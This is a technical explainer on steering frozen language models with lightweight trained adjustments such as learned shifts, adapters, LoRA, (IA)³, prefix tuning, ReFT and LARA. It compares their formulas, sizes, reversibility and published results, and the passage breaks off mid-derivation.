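# Steering language models with lightweight fine-tuning, and how well the steering can be controlled

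## A frozen model, its hidden states, and what steering means

Lightweight fine-tuning methods change how a language model behaves without changing the model's own weights. A model whose own weights stay fixed is called a *frozen model*. Developers train a small extra component, an *adjustment*, which alters the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Researchers have tried to change models' tone, their truthfulness, the language they answer in and the requests they refuse, and they call this *steering*. Steering may not give reliable control, because a model can show the wanted behaviour in a demonstration and lose it on the next question, or show it everywhere but perform worse on its tasks.

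### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Present-day models work on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, loosely called weights, which are the numbers set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

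The computation runs through a stack of *layers*. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes another list of the same length and adds it to the current one. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*. For a token that enters layer ℓ with hidden state h(ℓ),

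h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where f(ℓ) is the layer's contribution, computed from this token's hidden state and those of the tokens before it. The earlier tokens come in through *attention*, the part of a layer that moves information from one token's stream into another's. After the last layer, a final step converts the sum into next-token probabilities.

Anything a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. A vector added from outside at layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer, just as the model's own contributions do. Elhage and colleagues put the stream's width at hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. No single number has a fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So if a model represents formality in some simple way, we should look for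 a direction in that space. Elhage and colleagues experimented on stripped-down models of at most two layers, but the additive structure is part of the design of large models too.

### Training with and without the original weights

Training works by *gradient descent*. The model processes a stretch of real text and computes a probability for the token that actually follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the right token had a high one. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and the training program moves each parameter a small step the other way:

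θ ← θ − η∇L

In this update, θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Repeating this update over trillions of tokens is called *pretraining*. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model learns a great deal from pretraining, such as that roses are flowers, that "enormous" means bigger than "big", and who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on questions with answers and other instructions, which makes a useful response the likely continuation of a request.

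*Full fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on new examples and can change every parameter. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists its drawbacks: heavy computation, storage for another complete model, and *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities under new training. Lightweight methods freeze the original parameters and update only new ones. This reduces the work by less than one might expect from the parameter count, because the gradient must still pass backwards through frozen layers to reach the new parameters, and somebody still has to collect the examples.

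### One behaviour by three routes

Suppose a shop wants its model to answer formally. When asked about a refund, the model currently writes "Sure thing, just bring it back with the receipt!" The shop would prefer "Refunds are available on presentation of the original receipt."

The easiest way to steer the model is with a *prompt*. The shop puts "Answer in formal English" before every customer's question and doesn't train anything. Attention carries information from the instruction's tokens into the hidden states of the answer, which makes formal wording more probable.

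With full fine-tuning, the shop would gather perhaps a few thousand questions with formal answers and run gradient descent on all the weights. The result would be a second model as large as the first. If the shop later wanted casual answers for one group of customers, it would have to train again or keep the old model running as well.

An adjustment can use the same few thousand examples on a frozen model. The simplest kind is a *learned shift*, a single trained vector v that a program adds to the hidden state at some layer, whatever the question:

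h → h + λv

Gradient descent finds a v that makes the formal answers likely. The multiplier λ is the *strength*, which the shop can change while the model is in use. Setting λ = 0 restores the original model exactly. Other adjustments (adapters, LoRA, scaling vectors, modules that read a written instruction) differ in how they compute the change.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, put the three routes into one notation. Prompting changes the context, fine-tuning changes the parameters, and steering of the h + λv kind changes the residual-stream state. All three end in a probability distribution over outputs, and there one can compare them. The boundary between the last two is softer than it looks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the output of one of the model's linear steps as

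(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where W and b are the original weight matrix and bias and the m's are strengths. LoRA supplies a ΔW and an added vector is a Δb, so in this form both are weight updates that one can scale or take away. "Frozen" describes what training left untouched. It does not mark off a different kind of arithmetic.

Any adjustment to a model should be compared with prompting, which needs no training and which anyone can do. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes written instructions as the default way to steer several behaviours at once, and notes that earlier work on combined steering, with one exception, did not compare against them, which is a serious omission. Cai and colleagues tested five simple format rules on three models. Prompting succeeded at least 86% of the time on every one, while vectors extracted from recorded hidden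 states never produced a required closing sentence. However, Ostermann and colleagues point out that prompts are sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples, and that they have to fit in a limited context.

### Changing a behaviour and teaching a fact

*Steering*, in the broad sense, is changing how a model behaves across many inputs. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) uses "inference-time steering" for methods that shift the model's internal states while it runs, without changing its weights. Ostermann and colleagues also reserve the word for changes to internal states, and argue that these should count as a form of *adaptation*, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably modifies behaviour to meet new requirements. Calling steering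 a form of adaptation in this sense assumes that it is reliable, which an evaluation would have to establish.

Teaching a fact is a different job. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the change bears on a handful of questions, each with a right answer, and nothing in the frozen model contains the new number. Formality bears on nearly every question, and the model met formal prose throughout pretraining. Xu and colleagues measure steering with pairs of answers that make the contrast plain. For a request to write a short restaurant review, one answer praises the food and the other complains about it. Both are acceptable reviews, and the measure of preference is

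log [ P(positive answer) / P(negative answer) ]

Steering changes this ratio. In practice, the same training examples can both steer a model and teach it facts. If the shop's formal answers all mention a 14-day limit, the model may learn the limit along with the tone.

### Five things that "control" can mean

A claim that some method "controls" formality may be about any of five properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

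*Efficacy* is how far the intended behaviour appears, and *specificity* is how far everything else stays the same. The shop's model might answer every customer in flawless formal English but now get 17 × 24 wrong, which is efficacy without specificity. A common way to look for such damage is to compare the model's scores with and without the adjustment. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does this for language quality, general capabilities, and safety and reliability. Specificity without efficacy also occurs. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model to rewrite texts to a requested reading difficulty or formality, and it copied the source word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases.

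One part of control is strength, meaning whether a user can set how much of the behaviour appears. A steering vector can be effective without allowing this. For example, a formality vector might do nothing at λ = 0.5 and produce prose as formal as a legal contract at λ = 1, with no setting that produces polite but friendly text.

Chang and colleagues measure strength and specificity geometrically. They score each text on several scales from 0 to 1 and treat the scores as coordinates. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. *Orthogonality* is the movement perpendicular to that direction, divided by the total distance moved. For example, a text might score 0.3 for formality and 0.4 for reading difficulty, and a user might ask to raise formality to 0.7 without changing difficulty. If the rewrite scores 0.6 on both, miscalibration is 0.1/0.4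 = 0.25. The text moved 0.3 in formality and 0.2 in difficulty, a total distance of about 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.36, or roughly 0.55.

Training can also reduce miscalibration without reducing orthogonality. When Chang and colleagues used a form of LoRA to train the small Llama model to minimize total error, mean miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29, while mean orthogonality went from 0.15 to 0.16. The starting orthogonality figure makes the untrained model look somewhat better than it is, because copying a text scores perfectly on that measure. Still, the model learned to change the requested attribute by about the right amount, but training did little to prevent unrequested changes to other attributes. Formality and reading difficulty are hard to separate in any case, as the models in the study tended to make text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read.

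*Reliability* is how consistently the effect holds across inputs, settings and training runs. A model can give formal answers 90% of the time and still be unreliable if it answers every question about complaints casually. An adjustment can also be reliable without much efficacy, for example if it adds one "kindly" to each answer but doesn't remove the slang.

Cai and colleagues give a formal condition that covers part of this. For a given context, the average behaviour scores must fall inside an acceptable region, and the average usefulness scores must stay above a floor. The region can be an interval, so it can account for strength, and the floor accounts for specificity. They add that a steering method is not necessarily better if it raises the target score by substantially damaging the original task. But the condition applies to one context at a time. A method could meet it for the refund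 question and fail it for the next, so reliability must be tested separately over many contexts.

The last property is *resistance to contrary pressure*, meaning whether the behaviour survives when something in the input pushes against it. The shop's model may answer ten thousand ordinary questions formally, then drop the style as soon as a customer writes "talk normally, mate". Such a model is reliable on ordinary inputs but has no resistance. More resistance is not always better. The shop might want a customer's preference to override an adjustment to the model's tone, but not one that keeps it from giving out other people's addresses.

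### How Ostermann and colleagues rate the methods

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for comparing adaptation methods. They define reliability as stable behaviour under repeated trials, varied input and shifting conditions within a domain. Generalisation means the change carries over to settings absent from training, and specificity means the change is precise, with little spillover. Composability means several adaptations work together without harmful interaction. Reversibility means the change can be undone or modified without lasting effects on the model. The other three criteria are compute efficiency, data efficiency and usability.

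In their ratings, a plus means that studies commonly show the property under standard settings, and a minus means that studies systematically report a limitation or drawback. A zero means that the evidence is mixed or thin, or that the property depends strongly on the task. "Trained steering" refers to optimisation-based steering, chiefly ReFT, a method that learns changes to hidden states at chosen layers and token positions.

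| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity | Composability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Full fine-tuning | + | + | − | − | − |
| Adapters | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Trained steering | + | + | + | 0 | + |

These ratings summarise published work. Ostermann and colleagues ran no experiments for them and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Adapters get a plus for reliability because they perform close to full fine-tuning, and LoRA gets one because it matches or exceeds full fine-tuning on many tasks. Those results measure average performance, which is closer to efficacy than to consistency across inputs. Trained steering gets a plus for specificity because it allows a free choice of layers and positions. That choice does not guarantee that little else will change, since whatever enters the residual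 stream is available to every later layer.

LoRA gets a plus for composability, although the same paper says that clean composition of several LoRA modules "remains challenging". The paper gives full fine-tuning a minus for reversibility on the ground that going back means retraining from the base model, but a developer who kept a copy of the old weights can load them instead. It mentions the strength of an adjustment only briefly, under reversibility, and none of its eight criteria covers what happens when a user's instruction contradicts the adjustment.

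## Forms of small trainable adjustment

A full description of an adjustment includes its formula, where in the model it is applied, and the number of trained values. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a learned shift at every layer has about 40,000 trained values, and a typical set of adapters has about 11 million. The number of trained values is a poor guide to what an adjustment does. The formula is a better guide, because two adjustments can have the same effect on one input and very different effects on another.

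### Adjustments inside a layer

Each layer has two *sub-layers*. The *attention* sub-layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Comparing a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens gives a set of weights that add up to 1. The sub-layer averages the values using those weights, then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to produce its output. The *feed-forward* sub-layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function g, and multiplies the result by another matrix W₂. Both sub-layers add their output to the residual stream. Below, d is the width of the stream and L is the number of layers.

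An *adapter* sits at the end of a sub-layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put a small network there, so that the sub-layer's output u changes before it joins the stream:

u → u + W_up g(W_down u + c) + e

W_down reduces the d numbers to a much smaller set of m numbers, and W_up expands them back to d. The narrow middle gives the *bottleneck* adapter its name. Including the bias vectors c and e, one adapter has 2md + d + m trained values, and each layer gets two adapters. The matrices start near zero, so at first the adapter passes u through almost unchanged. Training can fail if the adapter changes u too much at the start.

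Houlsby and colleagues tested adapters on BERT, a language model with 330 million parameters. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, adapters scored 80.0 and full fine-tuning scored 80.4, though adapter tuning trained only 3.6% as many parameters per task. Training was unstable, so they ran it five times with different random seeds and kept the run that did best on validation data. A typical run may therefore score below 80.0.

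*LoRA* changes the product of a weight matrix W and its input x. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, add a second product:

Wx → Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a fixed constant. The *rank* r is small, often between 1 and 64. For any x, the added vector lies in the span of B's r columns. Adjusting a matrix that turns k numbers into n numbers requires r(k + n) trained values. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

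Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With 4.7 million trained parameters, the model wrote correct database queries for 73.4% of test questions, compared with 73.8% after full fine-tuning. Rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 on this task. Hu and colleagues don't expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and give the example of one in a different language from the pretraining data.

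Rank-one LoRA is close to a learned shift. B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so LoRA adds b multiplied by the number a·x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The algebra is the same in a language model. Unlike a plain shift, which always adds the same amount of b, rank-one LoRA adds an amount that varies with the input and can be negative.

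*Scaling vectors* multiply numbers that the layer has already computed. In a method called (IA)³, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, train three vectors per layer, for the keys, the values and the numbers inside the feed-forward sub-layer:

key → l_k ⊙ key

value → l_v ⊙ value

g(W₁x) → l_ff ⊙ g(W₁x)

The symbol ⊙ means that each number gets its own multiplier. There are L(d_k + d_v + d_ff) multipliers, where the d's are the lengths of the three lists, and all of them start at 1. Liu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 20 to 70 examples per task. Of the lightweight methods they compared, only (IA)³ was more accurate than full fine-tuning. All of the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about free text such as the shop's replies.

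*Prefix tuning* leaves the layer's arithmetic alone and gives attention something extra to look at. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, place p invented positions before the real text. At these positions, training sets the stored activations directly:

h_i = P[i] if i is a prefix position, and otherwise the model computes h_i as usual

In prefix tuning, real tokens can attend to a trained prefix as if it were text, though the prefix doesn't correspond to any words. According to the survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024), this method supplies trained keys and values in every layer, whereas the related *prompt tuning* trains vectors only at the model's input. A prefix of p positions in a model with L layers therefore has p × L × (d_k + d_v) trained values, where d_k and d_v are the total key and value dimensions in each layer.

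Because attention weights add up to 1, any weight given to the prefix is taken from the real tokens. If the prefix takes a share s, the average of the values changes from o to (1 − s)o + s·o_prefix, where o_prefix is the average of the prefix's own values. The share depends on each token's query, so the same prefix affects some tokens much more than others. Li and Liang matched full fine-tuning with about 0.1% of the parameters on describing data tables in words. On summarising news articles, a prefix of that relative size scored 35.05 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning. A longer prefix isn't always better. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy dropped significantly with more than 32 trained positions.

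### Adjustments on the residual stream

The remaining forms act on the running sum between layers. No weight matrix lies on that path, so LoRA cannot be used there, as *ReFT* (2024) points out.

The shop's learned shift was a single vector at one layer. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) train a vector for each layer and add it at every token position. This takes L × d trained values for L layers and vectors of length d. Mean accuracy over 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.746 with these shifts, 0.745 with rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 with no adjustment.

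*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the resemblance. It derives a first-order equivalence between changing weights and changing hidden states, and identifies the end of a layer as a good place to intervene. Training 0.04% of the parameters there came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. Because the equivalence is first-order, it holds for small changes but can fail for large ones, so it may not hold when a user turns the strength up.

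Scaling also works on whole hidden states. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply a vector by a single number:

h → h(1 + βα)

Training finds the value of each α. The strength of the adjustment is set by β, and a negative β reverses it. Each combination of layer, token position and place within the layer has its own α. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, so adjusting one place per layer for a 19-token prompt requires 48 × 19 = 912 α values. Adding a separate vector at each of these points would require 1,459,200 values, because each vector is 1,600 numbers long.

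Stoehr and colleagues wanted to learn which parts of a model matter for a task as well as to change its answer, so they trained for three aims together. An adjustment is *effective* if it flips the model's choice between a correct and a wrong token, for example between "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in". It is *faithful* if it leaves the probabilities of unrelated tokens about the same, and *minimal* if it acts at few points. The quantity to maximise is

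E + λ_F F + λ_M M

E is zero when the model always favours the correct token at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1. Otherwise, E is minus the average shortfall. F is minus the distance between the next-token probabilities with and without the adjustment. M is minus the sum of the absolute values of the trained numbers. The λ's are the weights on faithfulness and minimality.

Effectiveness corresponds to efficacy, and faithfulness is a narrow version of specificity, since it covers only the next token on the same kind of prompt. The formula for F also conflicts with the stated aim, because it compares the full probability distributions, including the two answer tokens. Only an adjustment that does nothing can get a perfect score of zero, so a developer who used F to choose between adjustments would partly reward weak ones.

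In these tests, scalars and added vectors offered similar trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, and scalars were much more minimal. But in a comparison on GPT2-Small with one group of settings, the scalars fell short by 1.57 on new prompts and the vectors by only 0.12. When the wording of the prompts changed, the shortfalls grew to 2.66 for scalars and 2.16 for vectors. Scalars tied to token positions are also limited because a prompt of a different length has different positions. Stoehr and colleagues address this with a variant that computes each scalar from the hidden state it multiplies.

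The main form of *ReFT* (short for representation fine-tuning), which edits hidden states at chosen layers and positions, is a low-rank one called *LoReFT*:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of the matrix R are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and each gives a direction in the stream. Rh gives the hidden state's current coordinates along these directions, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates learned in training. The formula replaces the current coordinates with the target ones and leaves everything perpendicular to the r directions unchanged. It has 2rd + r trained values at each layer. The idea comes from interpretability experiments in which researchers copy such coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another to test whether those directions represent a particular concept. LoReFT learns which coordinates to write in, so it needs no second run.

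On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests while training a number of values equal to 0.031% of the model's parameter count. LoRA averaged 74.7% with 0.826%, one kind of adapter 70.8% with 1.95%, another kind 72.3% with 3.54%, and prefix tuning 64.6% with 0.039%. The other methods' scores came from earlier papers, so the comparison is weaker than if every method had been run afresh. On four arithmetic tests, LoReFT scored 42.6%, below LoRA's 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that LoReFT's effect weakens in longer answers because it edits only some tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

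Applying the adjustment only while the model processes the prompt can still be enough for many tasks. Across 18 models and six tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that a trained LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was switched on only for the prompt, compared with 12% when it was switched on only for the answer.

LARA, from July 2026, is also a low-rank module on the stream, but it acts at every token. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, use

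h → h + (α/r)W↑W↓LN(h)

LN is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the hidden state to a standard mean and spread. W↓ reduces the result to r numbers, and W↑, which starts at zero, expands them back to d. Unlike an adapter, LARA has no nonlinear function between the two matrices and sits outside the layer. Ekin and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism isn't new. They place modules at six of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with r = 128. Each module has 397,824 trained values, nearly all in the two matrices, and the six modules have 2,386,944 in total.

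### Adding, multiplying and setting

To see how these formulas differ, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the first tracks how formal the shop's answer will be. One customer's question produces the hidden state (0.5, 3) and another's produces (4, 3). A shift adds 1.5 to the first number, a scaling vector multiplies it by 4, and a rank-one LoReFT sets it to 2. All three leave the second number unchanged.

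For LoReFT with R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0) and b = 2, the first number changes by 2 minus its current value, so it always ends at 2.

| Adjustment | From (0.5, 3) | From (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift: add 1.5 | (2, 3) | (5.5, 3) |
| Scaling: multiply by 4 | (2, 3) | (16, 3) |
| LoReFT: set to 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

A developer who looked only at the first question would think the three adjustments were identical. On the second, the shift makes an already formal answer somewhat more formal, and the scaling pushes it four times as far. LoReFT makes it less formal than it would have been with no adjustment at all. If a third question gave (−0.5, 3), the results for the first number would be 1, −2 and 2. The scaling would then make a casual answer more casual, because multiplication can only amplify, shrink or reverse what is already there. It does nothing to a zero. (The scaling here works number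 by number, as in (IA)³. A single activation scalar of 4 would also multiply the second number, turning (0.5, 3) into (2, 12).)

LoReFT can do more than set a fixed value. With W = R and b = 1.5, the formula adds 1.5 to the first number, as the shift does, and with W = 4R and b = 0, it multiplies that number by 4. LoRA also has some of this freedom, since the amount it adds depends on the input. So you can't tell which operation a trained adjustment performs from the name of the method. Training examples that resemble the first question don't determine the operation either, because all of the operations produce the same result on them.

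A constant shift affects the rest of the model differently depending on the hidden state it is added to. Many models divide a hidden state by its overall size before the next layer uses it. Suppose the shift adds 1.5 to the first number, and we then divide by the length. For (0.5, 3), the shift raises the first number of the result from 0.16 to 0.55, but for (4, 3) it raises it only from 0.80 to 0.88. Gröger and colleagues make the general point that a constant parameter need not have a constant effect, because later layers combine the shift with a hidden state that depends on the input.

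### Sizes on one model

Parameter counts are easier to compare on a single model. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and a residual stream 1,536 numbers wide. In each layer, the keys and values have 256 numbers each, and the hidden layer of the feed-forward sub-layer has 8,960. The counts for LARA, the shift and the two LoRA settings match those reported by Ekin and colleagues and by Gröger and colleagues. The other counts come from the formulas, with settings close to common ones.

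| Form | Setting | Trained values | Can merge into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shift | One vector per layer | 43,008 | Yes |
| Prefix | 10 positions | 143,360 | No |
| (IA)³ scaling | Every layer | 265,216 | Yes |
| LoReFT | Rank 8, every layer | 688,352 | No |
| LoRA | Rank 16, query and value matrices | 2,179,072 | Yes |
| LARA | Rank 128, six layers | 2,386,944 | No |
| LoRA | Rank 8, all seven matrices in each layer | 9.2 million | Yes |
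| Adapters | m = 64, two per layer | 11.1 million | No |

The shift is the smallest because it has one number for each place in the stream. LoRA on all seven matrices needs more than 200 times as many, even at rank 8, because every matrix gets its own A and B. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increased LoRA's trainable parameters on this model from 1.2 million to 74 million, but changed accuracy across all the models by only 0.003.

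Ekin and colleagues compared LARA with the table's rank-16 LoRA, which is about 9% smaller. They first trained both on a collection of mostly Python code and measured *perplexity* (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. In a second comparison, they measured how often the trained model favoured the preferred answer in a pair.

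| Measure | Frozen model | LoRA | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out code | 5.34 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Perplexity on general instructions | 29.54 | 6.74 | 7.50 |
| Accuracy on preference pairs | 0.55 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

Ekin and colleagues conclude that LARA matches LoRA. The preference result supports rough equality but not a lead for LARA, because the difference between 0.613 and 0.625 is only three of the 256 test pairs. On perplexity, the methods are less even than they look. Perplexity is an exponential of the average loss, so we should compare its logarithms. On that scale, LARA leads by about 0.03 on code and LoRA leads by about 0.11 on general instructions. The general instructions are further from the training examples, so LoRA's lead matters more if the adjustment has to work outside them.

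The LoRA setup used for comparison may also have favored LARA. It covered only the query and value matrices, and *ReFT* cites earlier work that found applying LoRA to attention alone to be suboptimal. A rank-2 LoRA on all seven matrices would have been a fairer test, with about 2.3 million trained values, between the two sizes that Ekin and colleagues tested. They used one model and one code collection, and say that their result shows parity only for a code fine-tuning task.

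### Merging and switching off

Some adjustments can disappear into the weights once training is over. For LoRA, the developer computes W + (α/r)BA and stores the result in place of W. The model then runs exactly as fast as before. (IA)³ merges too, because multiplying the output of a matrix is the same as multiplying the rows of the matrix:

l ⊙ (Wx) = (l ⊙ W)x

A shift can be merged into the model as a bias if the program adds it at every position. The layer already adds the output of its final matrix to the residual stream, so the vector can be added to that output.

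Adapters can't be merged into the model's weights because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices. A prefix can't be merged either, because it adds extra positions, which no change to the weights can reproduce. LoReFT and LARA compute a correction from the residual stream, where no matrix can absorb it, and LoReFT also treats some positions differently from others. These forms therefore take extra time on every run, though LARA adds less than 0.2% to the model's arithmetic.

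Counting arithmetic operations can understate the delay, though, because adapters add steps that a processor has to run one after another. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 on one short input at a time and found that adapters made it 21% to 30% slower, depending on the design. With 32 long inputs at once, the slowdown was 2% to 3%.

Merging also has a drawback. If the shop merges its formal style into the weights, every customer in a batch gets formal answers, a limitation that Hu and colleagues mention for merged LoRA. If the adjustment stays separate, the program can apply it to one customer's text and skip it for the next, as Liu and colleagues intended (IA)³ to allow. A separate adjustment also keeps its own strength setting, and Ekin and colleagues use one to move between the frozen and the trained model. An unmerged LoRA can have a multiplier too, as in Xu and colleagues' formula, so Ekin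 and colleagues' claim that LoRA doesn't offer this control is true only of a merged LoRA.

The same distinction determines whether a developer can switch an adjustment off exactly. Ekin and colleagues report that removing LARA's modules restores the frozen model's computation bit for bit. If the original weights are still available, the other forms can also be switched off exactly, by skipping BA, dropping the prefix, setting the shift to zero or resetting the multipliers to 1. Houlsby and colleagues trained new values for the model's normalisation steps along with their adapters, so recovering the original model requires restoring the old values as well as skipping the adapters.

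Reversing a merge is less exact. Hu and colleagues suggest subtracting BA from the merged matrix to recover W, which is mathematically correct, but computers round their results. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996. This small error may never affect an answer, but the model is no longer identical to the original. For (IA)³, undoing the merge means dividing by the multipliers, which is impossible if training set any of them to zero. Saving a copy of the original weights avoids the problem, as it does with full fine-tuning.

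Switching the adjustment off partway through a conversation may not remove all of its influence. The program normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the adjustment was on when the model processed the customer's question, it affected those stored numbers, and later tokens will attend to them. Gröger and colleagues found that most of LoRA's gain arises while the model processes the input, which suggests that this influence can be large. To get the frozen model's answer, the program has to discard the stored numbers and process the conversation again.

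### Few trained values and large changes

Having few parameters does not guarantee that an adjustment is safe or that it changes behaviour only slightly. The parameter count is the number of values training could choose, and it doesn't measure how large those values are or how much of the computation they affect. The shift has 43,008 values, about 0.003% of the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it changes every token's hidden state at every layer. Doubling its strength doubles the change without adding any parameters.

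The most extreme example has 13 trained values. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduce LoRA to

W → W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and contain its strongest directions. The P's are random matrices. All of these stay fixed, and training changes only the v's. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so a handful of numbers can alter matrices throughout the model.

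Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school-level mathematics problems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes the ones with correct answers more likely. Training 13 values, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of values on worked solutions instead raised it to 83%. The researchers think training on worked solutions needs more capacity because the model has to learn every detail of them, relevant or not.

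The gain of 15 points depends partly on how the starting score is measured. In a second experiment with harder training problems, the same model's score on the school-level test before training is reported as 88.2%, and training 13 values raised it to 91.8%. The gains on more difficult tests were still large. Accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 30.0% to 54.5%, and the average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%, so training 13 values achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

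Measurements in GPT-3 help explain how so few trained values can have a large effect. Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 LoRA update with the query matrix it modified. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the original matrix had a size of 61.95 and the update had a size of 6.91. Along the update's own directions, however, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32, so the update was more than 20 times as large. A low-rank update can therefore greatly amplify a few directions that were weak in the original matrix while leaving most of the matrix alone.

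Increasing the strength of a useful adjustment can also make it harmful without changing its parameter count. Tripling the strength of the six trained LARA modules, for example, raised perplexity on code from 1.71 to 219. To find out how far an adjustment has changed the model, a developer therefore has to compare outputs with and without it, at the strength users will get.

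## Whether an adjustment adds an ability or selects an existing one

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained can't hold a method for solving word problems, so most of the method must already have been in the frozen model. Many researchers think that light fine-tuning in general mostly selects something the model can already do. If they are right, an adjustment won't produce a behaviour that the frozen model has no basis for, and many details of the resulting behaviour will depend on the frozen model.

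### The case for selection

The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence for it in earlier work. Training on a thousand examples can make a pretrained model good at following instructions, training less than 1% of the parameters is often enough, and a well-designed prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the model already had the ability.

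Part of this dispute is about the word "ability". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace it with a quantity. The complexity C of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. Access to a model's weights makes the program shorter, and the saving is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

Here T is the task at the chosen score and θ is the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the shortest length. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to strong performance. For comparison, a learned shift on Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up 86 kilobytes at two bytes per value. But after pretraining alone, models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training shortened these by several orders of magnitude.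 So an ability can be present after pretraining and still require a long program to bring it out.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no later training can bring out a capability that pretraining didn't supply. It bases this on a model that became good at explicit reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. This is good evidence that the ability was already there, but it doesn't show that training can never add a new one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can teach a two-layer network a feature unseen in pretraining while preserving the old ones. Such networks are much smaller than language models, but the result shows that the claim doesn't hold for all neural networks.

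Gröger and colleagues offer a more detailed argument for selection, and experiments can check each step of it. They argue that fine-tuning changes the hidden states of every input in nearly the same way, and that this common change produces most of the gain. A change that is the same for every input doesn't depend on the question, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model.

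### Splitting the change into a shared and a varying part

Take the hidden state at some layer for an input x, once with fine-tuning and once without, and call the difference F(x). Averaging F(x) over many inputs gives a *shared part* F̄, which is a single vector. The *varying part* F̃(x) is whatever remains for each input:

F(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

Because the varying part averages to zero, the squared lengths add up:

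average of ‖F(x)‖² = ‖F̄‖² + average of ‖F̃(x)‖²

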